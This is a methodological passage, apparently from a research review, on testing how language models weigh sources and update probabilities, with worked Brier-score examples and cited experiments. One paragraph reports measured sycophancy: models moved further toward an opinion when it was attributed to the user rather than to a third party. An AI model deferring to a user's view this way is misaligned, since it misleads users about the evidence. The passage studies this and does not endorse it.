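### Consistency with the model's own judgments

When a prompt gives no numbers, an experimenter can ask the model for them. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the prior probability of an outcome, such as a successful negotiation, and for the probability of a piece of evidence if that outcome occurs and if it does not. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior these numbers imply, then compared it with the posterior the model stated. When the prompt included nobody's opinion, the typical gap ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B.

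The method has an advantage for moral and cultural questions, which may have no agreed answer. But a model can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong about how reliable its sources are. Suppose it assigns 90% accuracy to a popular website and 60% to an obscure bulletin, when the true figures are reversed. The two sources answer a yes-or-no question independently, each source's accuracy is the same whichever answer is true, and the prior probability of each answer is 50%.

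| Reports | Model's posterior for "yes" | Posterior from the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Website says "yes", bulletin says "no" | 86% | 14% |
| Both say "yes" | 93% | 93% |

The model applies Bayes' theorem correctly in both rows, so its consistency error is zero. But when the website says "yes" and the bulletin says "no", its expected Brier score is 0.63, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The mistake doesn't show in the second row, because swapping the two reliabilities makes no difference when the sources agree. A test of trust should therefore include sources that disagree.

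The result can also depend on whether the experimenter asks the questions in one conversation or in separate ones. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics. When the questions were in separate conversations, models usually contradicted themselves in more than half of the cases. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 10%. Seeing its earlier answers may help a model make its numbers consistent without making them more accurate.

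Atwell and colleagues also added a user's opinion to the prompt, but gave it no weight when calculating the posterior. Agreeing with the user sometimes reduced the measured error, because the model had revised too little and the user's opinion pushed it in the right direction. As a control, they attributed the same opinion to a third party. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.07 further in log-odds when the opinion came from the user, and Llama 3.2 1B moved 1.16 further. This difference measures favouritism only if the user and the third party are equally likely to be right.

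### The direction of a revision

Sometimes the direction of the correct revision is clear but its size isn't. Guo and colleagues told two small models that "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" favoured a certain answer. If the actor knows the truth, this claim should make the answer less probable, and if not, it should make no difference. Instead, the claim raised the answer's log-odds by 0.44 on average, enough to move a probability from 30% to 40%. Attributing the claim to "my dog" raised them by at least 2, enough to move a probability from 30% to 76%.

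A model can pass a test of direction while revising its belief by the wrong amount, as with Jhang's labelled inferences. The correct direction may also depend on facts missing from the prompt. In the example of the advocate with a list of witnesses, a quoted "yes" can lower belief if it reveals that earlier witnesses said "no".

A related test is whether the model revises its beliefs more for a better source. The experimenter needs to know which source is better on the question at hand, because a source with a good general record may not be reliable on that question. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives invented informants a record of accuracy and compares its influence on natural and spiritual explanations of the same event. The paper doesn't count a weaker influence on the spiritual explanations as an error.

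### The order of reports

The order of independent reports on a fixed fact shouldn't matter, so an experimenter can shuffle them and check whether the answer changes, even without knowing how reliable the witnesses are. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) puts the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with neutral text in the other places. Four models changed their belief more when the evidence came first.

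A model that ignores all evidence passes this test perfectly, and so does one that gives every witness too much weight in every position. Averaging a model's answers over all orders also removes the effect of order, but the average can still be wrong.

The test applies only when the order of the reports carries no information, as *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) points out. If two messages give different employers for the same person, the later one should often count for more, because the person may have changed jobs. Order also matters if the second witness heard the first. The prompt should therefore state that the fact did not change and that the witnesses reported separately.

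### Known outcomes over many questions

An experimenter with enough questions whose answers are known can score a model's probabilities against the truth. Unlike a consistency test, this would expose the model that confused the website's reliability with the bulletin's. But the result is meaningful only if the sources in the test err about as often as the model has reason to expect.

Suppose a source is right 90% of the time, and a model with an even prior correctly assigns 90% probability to each claim the source makes. In ordinary use, the model's expected Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a model that ignores the source and stays at 50%. If the experimenter selects only cases in which the source is wrong, the first model scores 0.81 and the second still scores 0.25, so the test would reward ignoring a good source.

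Ashkinaze and colleagues scored models partly on whether they revised more when a claim was closer to the truth than their first answer. Four of their five multipliers made the claim false, whichever site it came from, so giving more weight to the better sites couldn't help a model find the truth, but prior knowledge of the rough answer could. This may be why newer and larger models scored higher on this measure without improving at judging sources.

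Shapira and colleagues argue that a revision should be judged by the information available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer. An experimenter can follow this principle and still score against outcomes by using a representative sample of what each source actually reported, including its mistakes. Such a sample would show whether a model's trust leads to accurate beliefs on average, but a model with a good average may still trust some sources too much and others too little. Scoring each source separately would reveal those errors but require many more questions.
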